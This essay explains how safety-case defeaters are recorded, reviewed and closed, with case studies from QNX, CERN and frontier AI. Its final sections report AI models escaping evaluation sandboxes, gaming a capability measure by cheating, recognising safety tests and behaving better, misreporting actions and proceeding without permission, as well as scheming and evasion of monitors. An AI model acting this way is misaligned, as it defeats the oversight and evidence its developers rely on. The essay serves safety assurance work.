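Viger and Bloomfield both want the model to support experts rather than replace them. The order of work seems important. Engineers who write their own list of defeaters before seeing the model's have to think about the system for themselves, and the model's suggestions can fill gaps. If they start with the model's list, they may spend their effort judging its suggestions and never ask what is missing. Bloomfield says that generating defeaters with a model is "somewhat addictive" and can displace actual thinking.

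The model can do the repetitive work, such as applying the three questions to every element of a 500-element case, suggesting specific versions of a vague doubt, or providing a second opinion. Experts have to decide which doubts are plausible for this system, which would matter most, and what would resolve them. They also need to look for assumptions in the wording of the claims, since GPT-3.5 did worst at finding these. Using two models may add some variety, as it did for Bloomfield, but overlap between their lists doesn't prove that the search is complete.

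Graydon and Lehman are more sceptical. They surveyed 14 works on language models and safety arguments, eight of which described a study of effectiveness, and concluded that none had shown the models to be effective. They point out that supervising a model is a different task from finding defeaters, and that nobody knows how well people can supervise one. Thinking about the system is also the expensive part of the work, so a model that mainly saves typing won't save much money.

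If a language model is useful because it has absorbed patterns of past defeaters, engineers might do just as well with a checklist of those patterns. A fair trial would therefore compare reviewers who have a model, reviewers who have something like Gohar's taxonomy, and reviewers who have neither. It would record how many serious defeaters each group found and how long it took.

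## How defeaters change the review of a safety case

Finding a defeater is of little use unless somebody deals with it. In an ordinary review of the keypad case, the reviewer reads the finished argument and sends the developer a list of comments. For example, the reviewer might ask, "Are you sure these are the only design errors?" The developer replies that the engineers agreed on the list at a design meeting, and the comments and replies go into a folder. The argument itself doesn't change, so someone who reads it a year later won't know that the question was raised.

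The same objection is much harder to ignore if the reviewer enters it in the case as a defeater. Under the Assurance 2.0 rules, the top claim is unsupported until somebody refutes the defeater, revises the case to deal with it, or accepts it with written reasons. The developer could not just reply that the list was agreed at a meeting, but would have to produce a failure analysis, add the missing error, or explain why the device is safe enough even if the list is incomplete.

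Defeaters can also change when the review happens. According to Hawkins, people usually look for challenges only once the safety case is complete, and this is mostly done by people who didn't write it. Developers then have little reason to think about how their own argument could fail. In his method, developers challenge each layer as they write it, and independent reviewers then look for further challenges, often at project milestones. The reviewers may know about problems with similar devices, or notice assumptions that the developers never wrote down.

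### Five ways to answer a challenge

Hawkins gives developers five ways to answer a challenge, and illustrates them with his infusion pump:

- **Rebut it.** Somebody might modify the pump and make it unsafe. The developers reply that their tests before release show the pump to be tamper-proof.
- **Change the system or the argument.** A report on earlier pumps describes allergic reactions to the materials, a hazard missing from the log. The developers add it to the log and add a claim about it to the argument.
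- **Add a confidence argument.** The design document might not match the pump that the factory makes. The developers argue that qualified engineers wrote the document and that other people checked it for errors.
- **Add an operational argument.** Hospital staff might not use the pump as planned. The answer relies on training and on independent audits of how staff use it.
- **Monitor for the problem.** The hazard log may still be incomplete, so users need a way to report new hazards.

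The developers can finish the rebuttal and the change before the pump leaves the factory. But the audit reports, the training records and any reports of new hazards won't exist until hospitals are using the pump. A regulator who approves the pump before then is relying partly on a promise to provide evidence later. Marking these challenges as refuted would hide that, while leaving them open would block approval indefinitely. A reasonable compromise would be to accept each one as a residual doubt until a fixed date and record what evidence is due by then.

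### Planning for evidence that doesn't exist yet

Diemert and colleagues have a more detailed way to handle late evidence, which they call incremental assurance. The case includes the evidence the team already has, the evidence it still expects, and rules that rate the confidence each combination would justify as unknown, low, moderate or high.

One example is motivated by work on a safety case that Raytheon Canada developed for an air traffic management system. Controllers give each aircraft a code, which the software uses to identify it. If two aircraft in the same airspace have the same code, the system might display one aircraft's altitude as the other's, and the two could end up too close together. Duplicate codes are not especially rare, but controllers and pilots normally resolve them quickly. The safety claim therefore sets a tolerable duration for a duplicate, in seconds.

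One defeater is that an arriving aircraft may have a code that another aircraft is already using. The answer is that the system will detect the duplicate and that somebody will resolve it in time. Software tests, simulations and historical data support the claim about detection, but the simulations may not have covered a wide enough range of conditions. Diemert and colleagues list two pieces of evidence against this doubt:

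- The simulation scripts come from real operations.
- The scripts cover the hazardous scenarios that the team has identified.

The evidence about hazardous scenarios is not yet available. Under the rules in the case, confidence in the range of the simulations is low at best without that evidence and would be high with it. The low confidence also applies to the claims that the simulations support, so for now the team can't claim high confidence that it has dealt with arriving aircraft.

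A reviewer can see from this what is missing and how much it matters. The team has also stated what the evidence is worth before seeing it, which should make it harder to lower the standard later if the analysis is never completed. But the team chooses the confidence levels itself, and Diemert and colleagues say that they are still researching how to combine different levels formally. The plan also doesn't oblige the developer to complete the missing analysis. If the regulator grants permission without making it conditional on that analysis, the developer has little reason to do the work.

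### Who may raise a defeater and who may close it

Bloomfield and colleagues want developers to raise doubts about their own case, and say evaluators can also use defeaters to ask for an explanation. They don't want anyone to treat a defeater as criticism. That view is probably easier to accept early in a project than the week before a deadline, when any new defeater makes the top claim unsupported.

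Neither Bloomfield and colleagues nor Hawkins set out who has the authority to close a defeater. If developers can close defeaters on their own, they can dismiss an objection just as easily as they dismissed the comment about the list. If only the person who raised a defeater can close it, one stubborn reviewer can hold up the whole project. One workable division of responsibility is as follows:

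| | Raising defeaters | Closing defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Throughout development | Proposes a refutation, a revision or a reason to accept the doubt |
| Independent assessor | At milestones and before submission | Checks whether the proposal answers the objection |
| Regulator | While assessing the submitted case | Decides whether the answers and accepted doubts are good enough to give permission |

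Suppose an assessor objects that the keypad trial used only young engineers. The developer runs another trial with nurses on a night shift and proposes to mark the defeater as refuted. The assessor reads the new results and either agrees or explains what is still missing. If they can't agree, a senior manager responsible for safety can accept the doubt, but the assessor's disagreement stays in the record, where the regulator can see it.

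The regulator should probably raise defeaters, let the developer answer them, and record its decision separately, rather than close defeaters inside the developer's case. At British nuclear sites, for example, the company that runs the plant is responsible for its safety case. An inspector who edits the case to settle objections becomes partly responsible for it, and may then find it harder to judge.

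Whoever accepts a doubt should also sign their name to it. *Defeater Cards* recommends recording contributors' professional background but not their identity, to protect their privacy. Anonymity makes more sense for an engineer who raises an unwelcome doubt than for a manager who accepts a risk on behalf of patients. The Nimrod project team classed a fatal fire risk as "Tolerable", and people can apply a label like that more easily if they don't have to sign it.

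The record should include the defeaters the team has closed. Hawkins points out that if a developer deletes a challenge after dealing with it, readers won't know that anyone had thought of it, or why the argument took its present form. Keeping every challenge in the main diagram would soon make the argument hard to follow, so he suggests a separate view that readers can turn on when they need it. An assessor should look at this view first, because a badly refuted defeater does more harm than an open one, which still blocks the top claim.

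### Telling an examined step from one nobody read

Reviewers can use a defeater to explain an objection, but they have no way to record that they examined a step and found nothing wrong. In Assurance 2.0, each step counts as sound by default, so a step that three experts studied for a day without finding a problem looks the same as a step that nobody read.

Hawkins says that checking for challenges and finding nothing significant is important in itself, because it builds confidence in the case. If so, the check is worth recording. A useful entry for one step in the keypad case might look like this:

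- **Step:** from clean user logs to clear markings, in version 3 of the case.
- **Reviewer:** a specialist in medical device design from outside the project.
- **Material read:** the trial plan and the original logs.
- **Looked for:** types of user, conditions and errors that the trial could have missed.
- **Result:** no new defeaters.
- **Review again if:** the keypad layout or the intended users change.

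The entry lets a later reader judge whether the search could have found a flaw, whereas a tick box would record only the result. For example, "no new defeaters" is very weak evidence that none exist if the reviewer read only a summary of the logs. The version number also shows when the check is out of date.

Assurance 2.0 could do something similar with its existing rules. Before the review, the team could attach the doubt "nobody independent has examined this step" to every step, and the top claim would stay unsupported until reviewers had dealt with every one of these doubts. But a large case would then start with hundreds of identical defeaters, and a tired reviewer might clear them in batches. The original form of eliminative argumentation has less of a problem here, because authors must either raise a doubt about each inference rule or mark the rule as needing none. However, the mark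 doesn't show that anyone besides the author has considered the step.

No form can prove that a reviewer was careful, but one way to check would be to plant known flaws in a copy of the case before the review. If the reviewers find only three out of ten, the steps they left unchallenged don't deserve much trust.

### Defeater Cards

Usman Gohar and five colleagues at Iowa State University published *Defeater Cards* in June 2026. They propose a standard form for recording each defeater, and based it on a survey of 46 papers, together with their own experience of writing safety cases. Some of the papers are about related subjects, such as audits of AI systems and records of software design decisions, because few papers discuss how to document defeaters. Two of the researchers coded the papers independently and then reconciled their results. The team derived 16 criteria from this work, which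 fall under five themes:

| Theme | What the record should include |
|---|---|
| Provenance | How somebody found the defeater; what event prompted it; the version of the system and the stage of the project |
| Auditability | The contributors' expertise; a trail of what they added and challenged |
| Justification and scope | Reasons for including, prioritising or dismissing the defeater; its assumptions; its severity and likelihood; the operating conditions; the affected component |
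| Mitigation | The proposed mitigation and its limits; monitoring and triggers for another look; remaining risks; how reliable the mitigation and its evidence are |
| Dialogue | Challenges and replies; the status of the defeater and the decisions made at each review |

The form itself asks six questions: what, why, who, when, where and how. One completed card concerns a small drone that flies beyond its pilot's line of sight. The claim in question is that the drone reliably detects and identifies all nearby hazards in the air. In shortened form, the card reads as follows:

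| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the problem? | The drone combines radar, optical sensors and position signals broadcast by other aircraft. When these disagree, it can switch back and forth between "avoid" and "ignore". |
| Why does it matter? | The argument assumes that several sensors are more reliable than one, but if they are badly calibrated, combining them amplifies their errors. In two of eight test flights, the drone took evasive action late. |
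| Who examined it? | People with expertise in safety assurance, machine perception and flight regulations. |
| When does it happen? | In glare near the horizon or under partial cloud. It appeared in 15% of 100 test missions. |
| Where does it apply? | The part of the software that combines sensor data, on daytime flights in mixed visibility. |
| How can the team respond? | Stop the optical sensor from pointing too close to the sun. Not every airframe allows this, and the drone could still miss another aircraft, so it also needs cautious alerts and emergency procedures. |

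The card's status is "Open". Its full text is much more useful than "unless the sensors disagree", because a reviewer can check whether the parts fit together. Here they don't fit perfectly. Keeping the sensor away from the sun deals with glare, but not with the radar clutter and partly hidden objects that the full description also mentions. The card also says that delays of more than 1.5 seconds violated a two-second limit, without explaining how. Both gaps are worth raising in a review, and a reviewer would not have found them from a one-line defeater.

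The Iowa team complains that some published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work". Asking when and where a failure would happen forces people to be more specific. When the team wrote a second card, about a circuit made of DNA, the questions revealed assumptions about reaction speeds left unstated in the original argument.

So far the evidence comes only from the people who designed the form. They have published twelve more cards covering seven systems and report that reviewers could understand them, but they have left user studies for later. Nobody has yet shown that reviewers with cards find more problems or make better decisions. Each card also has about two dozen fields, so a case with 100 defeaters would need about 2,400 entries, although software could fill in some of them. The designers recommend starting with systems that change often and whose maintainers are not the original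 developers, since those maintainers can't simply ask why someone dismissed a doubt. For other systems, it might be enough to complete full cards for serious defeaters and for any that the project team dismissed or accepted.

### Defeater hacking

A complete set of cards can still mislead. *Defeater Cards* uses the term "defeater hacking" for leaving out, misclassifying or selectively listing defeaters to make a case look more robust than it is. A keypad team could list 40 minor doubts about fonts, colours and labels, refute them all, and never mention that the keypad sometimes misses a press. The team could then report that it had resolved 40 out of 40 defeaters. More subtly, it could list the missed presses but classify them as a problem with the user manual.

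Teams can also do this unintentionally. When they are short of time, they tend to write down the doubts they know how to answer, which is the confirmation bias that defeaters were supposed to correct.

The paper suggests three possible safeguards, and each has limits. Formal criteria for completeness could require at least one recorded search for every claim, inference and piece of evidence. This would expose areas that nobody had examined, but a team could meet the requirement with trivial entries. Software could collect defeaters automatically from logs and past failures. The team could then no longer leave out a problem that hospitals had already complained about, such as missed key presses, but a new device has no complaints to collect. Assessment by outsiders is probably the most useful safeguard, as long as the outsiders see more than the team's own list. An assessor could read the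 design and the test results, write a separate list of defeaters, and only then compare it with the team's. One serious defeater that appeared only on the assessor's list would be better evidence of how well the team had searched than 40 refuted defeaters on the team's list.

Regulators could also avoid rewarding teams for resolving a large number of defeaters. If a submission has to report how many the team resolved, teams will find ways to increase the total.

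### BlackBerry QNX's seventh safety case

Most published reports on using defeaters come from people who use the method themselves. In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, Hobbs (2019) describes how his employer, BlackBerry QNX, used eliminative argumentation to certify its operating system. The company had prepared six safety cases for the product, in 2010 and every year from 2012 to 2016, and all six satisfied the external auditors. It wrote each argument twice, in GSN for the auditors and as a Bayesian belief network to convince its own safety engineers.

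For the 2018 certification, QNX kept GSN but added rebutting, undermining and undercutting doubts, and dropped the Bayesian network. It found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed, some in the company's procedures and some in the product. Hobbs describes three of them:

- Programmers had to publish the results of static analysis whenever they submitted code for review. They did so the first time, but not always when they resubmitted the code after changes.
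- QNX was supposed to send customers a regular document about bugs that might affect safety. It did not always keep to the schedule.
- Engineers tested the core of the operating system by deliberately introducing faults, but these were not fully representative of the random errors that occur in real use.

Hobbs thinks the wording of the question made much of the difference. In earlier years, the safety team had asked whether programmers were following the static analysis procedure. The programmers said yes, and a check of some random reviews supported their answer. In 2018, the team asked whether anyone could think of a time they had not followed it. Some programmers then mentioned the resubmissions, which had bothered them for some time but had never seemed serious enough to report.

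QNX fixed some of the problems at once. For those that would take longer to fix, it sent thirteen "concession requests" to its certification body, TÜV Rheinland. In each request, QNX admitted that it was not fully meeting part of the car safety standard ISO 26262, set out a plan to correct this, and promised regular progress reports. This is close to the review procedure described above, because the certifier could see each unresolved doubt and what QNX intended to do about it.

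The results are encouraging, but they don't show how much the method contributed. Hobbs acknowledges that an ordinary audit could have found all the problems he describes, although none had. Any determined new review of a seventh safety case might have found something, and he doesn't say how many of the twenty were serious. QNX could have tested his explanation about wording quite easily, by asking half the engineers whether they followed a procedure and asking the other half when they had not followed it. If the negative question worked just as well on its own, a company could get much of the benefit without a new notation.

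He also says that preparing one argument instead of two significantly reduced the work, but he doesn't say how many hours it saved. Most of the possible problems that engineers raised turned out to be unfounded, so some of the time saved must have gone into refuting them.

### The protection system at CERN

*Assurance Case Arguments in the Large*, by Millet, Diemert and colleagues, gives better figures on effort. It describes a safety case that they wrote for the Large Hadron Collider's machine protection system using eliminative argumentation, and made public in 2023. The case contains 509 elements, including 146 claims and 105 defeaters. Four people wrote it in about three months, working about 92 days between them. CERN's experts confirmed that ten of the defeaters exposed real risks that the system did not mitigate.

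Millet and colleagues say that the four authors had no prior knowledge of the protection system. However, three of them worked for Critical Systems Labs, which had done technical audits of the system between 2009 and 2012, and a later paper says that knowledge from this earlier work helped. A company without this history might need longer.

Software made a large case easier to manage. The team used Socrates, an editor developed by Critical Systems Labs, to link evidence to CERN's documents, check the structure of the argument, and let people in four time zones work on it together. They also used the rate at which they were adding new defeaters to judge when they understood the system well enough to ask CERN's experts useful questions. One of the main challenges was matching parts of the argument to details in the documents. Keeping the case consistent also took effort, because when they changed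 one branch, they sometimes had to make the same change in similar branches, and the software gave them little help in finding those. They also wanted a built-in glossary, because authors can easily use technical terms inconsistently.

In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2025) evaluated the same case, which has 506 elements by their count. They call its cost negligible compared with that of the protection system, which they estimate at about $200 million. This comparison shows that such a project could afford a safety case, but it doesn't show whether the case was worth writing. The effort figure also doesn't include fixing the problems that the case revealed.

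The team also asked CERN's experts about defeaters that were missing from the documents it had used. The experts confirmed them all and added only a handful of their own. Viger and colleagues conclude that eliminative argumentation has high precision and recall, meaning it raises few false doubts and misses few real ones. The result on false doubts is fairly convincing, since the experts knew the system well. The result on missed doubts is weaker, because the experts were responding to an existing list and might have thought of different defeaters without it. Three CERN experts are also among the paper's authors. A doubt missing from the public documents may still have been familiar to the engineers who built the system.

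Other evidence comes from many of the same people. Viger and colleagues cite a 2020 report by Simon Diemert and Jeff Joyce, also of Critical Systems Labs, as showing that industrial users find eliminative argumentation easy to learn and that it encourages critical review. Diemert and Joyce also co-authored the 2025 paper. Rees's *A Discussion and Evaluation of the use of Eliminative Argumentation* compares the method with other leading ways of assessing hazards and risks, again for the CERN system. But no published experiment seems to have had separate teams review the same safety case with and without defeaters.

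## Defeaters in safety cases for frontier AI

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that their developers should be able to explain why each system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Many developers are based in the United States, where they generally make that decision themselves and, unlike nuclear operators, mainly have to convince their own managers rather than an inspector.

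*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* distinguishes three kinds of argument, and each invites a different doubt:

- **Inability:** the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. But it might turn out to have the ability once somebody gives it better tools or instructions.
- **Control:** the model could cause the harm, but safeguards prevent it. But the model might get round the safeguards.
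- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause the harm, but there is good reason to trust it not to. But it might behave well only during tests.

### What developers have committed to

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards results that score well. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, and not internal or external deployment.

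By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had already introduced. The process requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before release.

Two items in the September guidelines resemble recorded defeaters. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists "dissents (pre-mortems)" and "residual risk completeness" among the headings. In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why, which is a good way to find defeaters. Mowshowitz worries about relying on a list of risks, which seems to be the completeness problem again. He welcomes the guidelines but doesn't think following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

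A dissent works like a defeater only if the training run can't go ahead until somebody has answered it. OpenAI recommends giving several senior managers a veto instead, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* on the Chinese news site IT之家. These managers, including the research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and any of them could stop the run. In their performance reviews, the managers in charge of the run would also answer for the safety case and any incidents.

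A veto is more powerful than a defeater in one way, because its holder doesn't have to prove anything. But an unanswered defeater blocks the top claim automatically, while a veto has no effect until a senior person decides to use it, possibly against the wishes of colleagues who want the run to continue. A developer could easily have both, and use the veto if the team closed a doubt too quickly.

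The reviewers named in both texts are OpenAI's own. In November, OpenAI said that its Safety Advisory Group may review decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, describes similar arrangements at other labs. Under a policy it has since rewritten, Anthropic planned to write an "affirmative case" that it had identified the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and reduced them to acceptable levels. It also planned to refer high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Google DeepMind planned to send its response plans to internal councils.

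Google DeepMind has also published a safety case about scheming, where a model secretly works against the people using it. But Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, report that developers don't currently supply customers with safety cases for the models they sell. A company that builds a product on one of these models therefore has to find many of the doubts itself.

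### Outside assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026. It described their work as complementing its safety cases, according to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months to find out whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. It will assess four claims, which could come straight from a safety case. The table adds an example of a doubt about each one:

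| Claim that Apollo will assess | Example of a doubt |
|---|---|
| Training did not give models an incentive for subversion | The assessors' sample of training data leaves out tasks where cheating scored well |
| Strong tests and red-teaming do not elicit subversion | The model recognises the tests and behaves well in them |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Nobody was monitoring some of that use |
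| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | The model can plan without writing its plan down |

All four doubts would undermine or undercut the evidence, and for each one the assessors would need to see more than the developer's summary. The doubt about monitoring is fairly realistic. OpenAI says it now monitors frontier models in "most" settings, including every internal use that involves tools, so some settings are not covered.

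The other three assessors have different tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, will search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce will see safety case documentation and examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

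OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but critics say the agreements fall well short. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that the assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replies that this kind of assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

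Access to employees may matter more than access to models for finding defeaters. BlackBerry QNX learned about its missed static analysis because somebody asked programmers about times they had not followed the procedure. An assessor is less likely to hear about such a lapse if they can question only approved employees and the company knows about the conversation. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

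The rules on publication are a little better. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess, so readers should see some of the unresolved doubts. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

### Objections from safety engineers

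Some specialists in conventional safety cases think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without following the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that most of the AI literature is only about whether a finished model is safe to deploy. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights are one part of the case for its safety. A frontier AI safety case, by contrast, tends to rest on the developer having tested the model at the end and found nothing wrong.

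This criticism affects where a team looks for defeaters. If the case begins with the finished model, the team has no reason to raise doubts about the choice of training data or a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read. OpenAI's September guidelines partly address this objection, since they apply during training. But Feakins and colleagues also object to writing separate safety cases for different stages of a model's life, because the stages affect one another. A model that learns to exploit flaws in its training tasks may do the same when customers use it, and a team writing the case for one stage could easily leave that doubt to the case for the other.

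Safety cases can also have faults in how the argument is built. In a published template for arguing that a model can't help with cyberattacks, the claim that the model "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks" rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. A reviewer can therefore record an undercutting defeater only against the claim as a whole.

Feakins and colleagues also criticize the suggestion that evaluators should review a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. They reply that the UK Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases. Their correction of the history is fair, but Haddon-Cave's proposal was mainly a change of name and emphasis, so we can learn little from it about whether a second team should write the strongest possible argument against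 releasing a model. Such an argument would be a large rebutting defeater with its own subcase, and a developer that can't answer it probably shouldn't release the model.

Feakins and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt believes safety cases have bad effects on how people think, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development, and that their field uses the term "paper safety" for a case written only to confirm a decision.

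Their own approach starts with risk management. Before writing the argument, a team identifies hazardous events, assesses and controls the risks, monitors them, and sets an acceptable level of risk. Their case study applies this to two hazardous events: a model with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but pursues different ones. This is a better starting point for finding defeaters than a list of test results, but deceptive alignment still interferes with the tests that would reveal it.

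### Which doubts to investigate first

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies Assurance 2.0 to the same cyberattack template. The top claim is that deploying the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Since any unresolved defeater blocks this claim, a team with a long list needs an order in which to work. The proposal uses four factors:

- How much the defeater could reduce confidence in the top claim.
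- Whether it could make the argument logically unsound.
- How likely it is that investigation would show the defeater to be true.
- How much effort it would take to resolve.

A simple way to combine three of these factors is to multiply the possible loss of confidence by the chance that the defeater is true, and divide by the effort. Here is an invented example for a model that is supposed to be incapable of serious cyberattacks:

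| Defeater | Chance it is true | Loss of confidence if true | Effort | Expected loss per week of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tests leave out industrial equipment | 10% | 30 points | 1 week | 3 points |
| The testers did not give the model the best available tools | 40% | 20 points | 4 weeks | 2 points |
| The argument covers known kinds of attack but not new ones | 50% | 5 points | 5 weeks | 0.5 points |

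The team should probably look first at the doubt about new kinds of attack, even though it scores low and these figures put industrial equipment first. This doubt concerns the soundness of the argument. If it is true, the case is missing a branch, and the confidence figures for the other branches don't add up to confidence in the top claim.

This order helps developers spend their time well, but a developer under pressure could misuse it. Doubts that take little effort to investigate rise to the top, and those that take more may still be open at the release date, when the developer will be tempted to accept them as residual doubts. The order also depends on who estimates the chance that a defeater is true. A team that believes in its model will give the most damaging doubts a low probability and put them off. This is a good reason to follow another of the paper's recommendations and involve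 "safety-case red-teamers" from outside the company whose explicit job is to find flaws in the argument.

To make the estimates more consistent, the paper proposes a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts usually makes estimates over several rounds. In this version, language models replace the experts. Other people can repeat the procedure and inspect the reasoning more easily than they could with a human panel. But repeatable estimates can still be wrong, especially if the models share blind spots.

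In a fragment of the case with only seven components, the team needed about 99.3% confidence in each one to have 95% confidence in the claim they supported, whether it added the doubts or multiplied the confidences. With 70 components, it would need more than 99.9% confidence in each. Few people could honestly claim that much confidence in a forecast of what attackers will do with a new model.

A developer could weaken the claim, for example by replacing "the system poses no cyber risk" with a stated limit on the probability of harm above a certain size. Confidence in the weaker claim may be higher, but readers then have to decide whether that limit is acceptable. Car electronics and aircraft software have standards for how much assurance is enough, but frontier AI has no established standard yet.

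### A measurement that depends on how cheating counts

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that ranged from 11.3 hours, if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, to more than 270 hours, if they counted as successes.

Suppose a developer's inability argument includes the claim that its model's time horizon is below 100 hours. Testing the model on one set of tasks gives a figure below 100 hours or above it, depending on how the testers score cheating. This dependence is a defeater that undermines the measurement as evidence. It leaves the claim unsupported, because nobody can tell from the result whether the model is too capable.

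Rewording the developer's premise would not remove the need for new evidence, such as results from tasks with the loopholes removed. The developer could restate the premise as "the horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure", which nobody could dispute. But the doubt would then apply to the inference drawn from it, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly.

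The cheating is also counter-evidence in another part of the case. If the safety argument relies on the model doing what its users intend, the team has to explain why the model didn't do so here. A team that simply discards the affected runs as bad data would improve its measurement of ability but lose one of its better sources of evidence about trustworthiness.

### A containment claim that turned out to be false

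In July 2026, OpenAI models taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation breached the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI had been using sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep a model away from outside systems.

Any safety argument that relied on those sandboxes needed a claim such as "a model under evaluation cannot affect systems outside the sandbox". The breach rebutted that claim, so the developer had to change the system, the claim or both.

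OpenAI paused some of its training and rebuilt its internal research systems with tighter limits. But Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that an internal research model exploited a misconfiguration in September to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, then resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October with internet access blocked. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

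This illustrates why a team should be slow to mark a defeater as addressed. Fixing one way out of a sandbox refutes the claim that the model can get out by that route, but not the much broader claim that it can get out. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape, which is a direct search for further defeaters.

OpenAI has also changed the argument. In its November text, the company says the incident showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone, and describes several layers of protection, including monitoring and training models to behave well. If one layer fails, another may prevent the harm or alert somebody in time.

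A safety argument that relies on several layers of protection needs a claim about how the layers fail together. Suppose one escape attempt in 100 gets past the sandbox and the monitors miss one attempt in 20. If the failures are independent, one attempt in 2,000 gets past both. But a model skilled enough to escape may also be good at avoiding notice. If the monitors miss half of the attempts that beat the sandbox, one attempt in 200 gets past both, ten times as many. "The same ability defeats both layers" is therefore one of the most important defeaters to investigate, and evidence about each layer on its own doesn't rule it out.

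Mowshowitz would like developers to record a model's attempt to do something forbidden as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it. A blocked escape attempt supports the claim about containment but is evidence against the claim that the model wouldn't try to escape. If the developer records only successful escapes, the second claim can stay marked "true" despite that evidence.

### Models that may recognise a test

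Unlike a keypad in a user trial, a language model may be able to detect that it is in a safety test and behave better as a result. This makes it easier for an unsafe model to pass, so a pass is weaker evidence of safety.

In the invented Test B, 95% of safe systems and 5% of unsafe ones pass. If unsafe models recognise the test half the time and always pass when they do, their pass rate rises to 52.5%. Safe models are then only about 1.8 times as likely to pass as unsafe ones, down from 19 times. If 100 safe and 100 unsafe models took the test, about 64% of those that passed would be safe, down from 95%. More tests of the same kind would help little, because a model that recognises one will probably recognise the others.

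OpenAI's September guidelines recommend tracking how often models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further progress. This would let a team measure an undercutting defeater. The measurement could miss cases, because a model may recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. OpenAI therefore also evaluates "monitorability", meaning how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. It advises developers not to let automated graders see that reasoning during training, so that models don't learn to hide it.

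Watching models in real use provides evidence that doesn't depend on a test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a few employees a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the tests before deployment hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. The failures added to the list of defeaters, but only after employees had begun using the model.

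### Evidence that ages within months

A reactor's safety case can rely on the same test results for years if the reactor doesn't change, but frontier developers replace their models so often that the model they tested may soon have few users. They may be tempted to reuse the evidence by arguing that the new model is a small improvement on one that passed.

Mowshowitz recounts that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out, because the new model was less honest about which actions it had taken and more likely to press ahead with tasks without asking permission. A safety argument that relied on GPT-6 Astra's results would have missed both problems. "This evidence comes from an earlier model" is the same undermining defeater as "the reviewed design is not the current design" in the keypad case, but with frontier AI it comes up every few months.

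People who buy access to a model also have this problem, and they have less information. Barrett and colleagues wrote a safety case for a fictional company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants a frontier AI agent to write some of the robots' code. They considered the danger that the agent might scheme. They started with Google DeepMind's published safety case as a possible component. While developing the argument about checking the agent's code, they withdrew a justification for oversight that their case had inherited and revised the related defeaters.

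Their claim about taking the agent down faced three challenges, all to do with timing: the delay between detecting a problem and responding to it, the possibility that the model would become more capable within the period the claim covers, and code already in shipped products. The last is a problem for any argument that relies on switching an agent off, because doing so does not fix a flaw in a robot already working in a factory.

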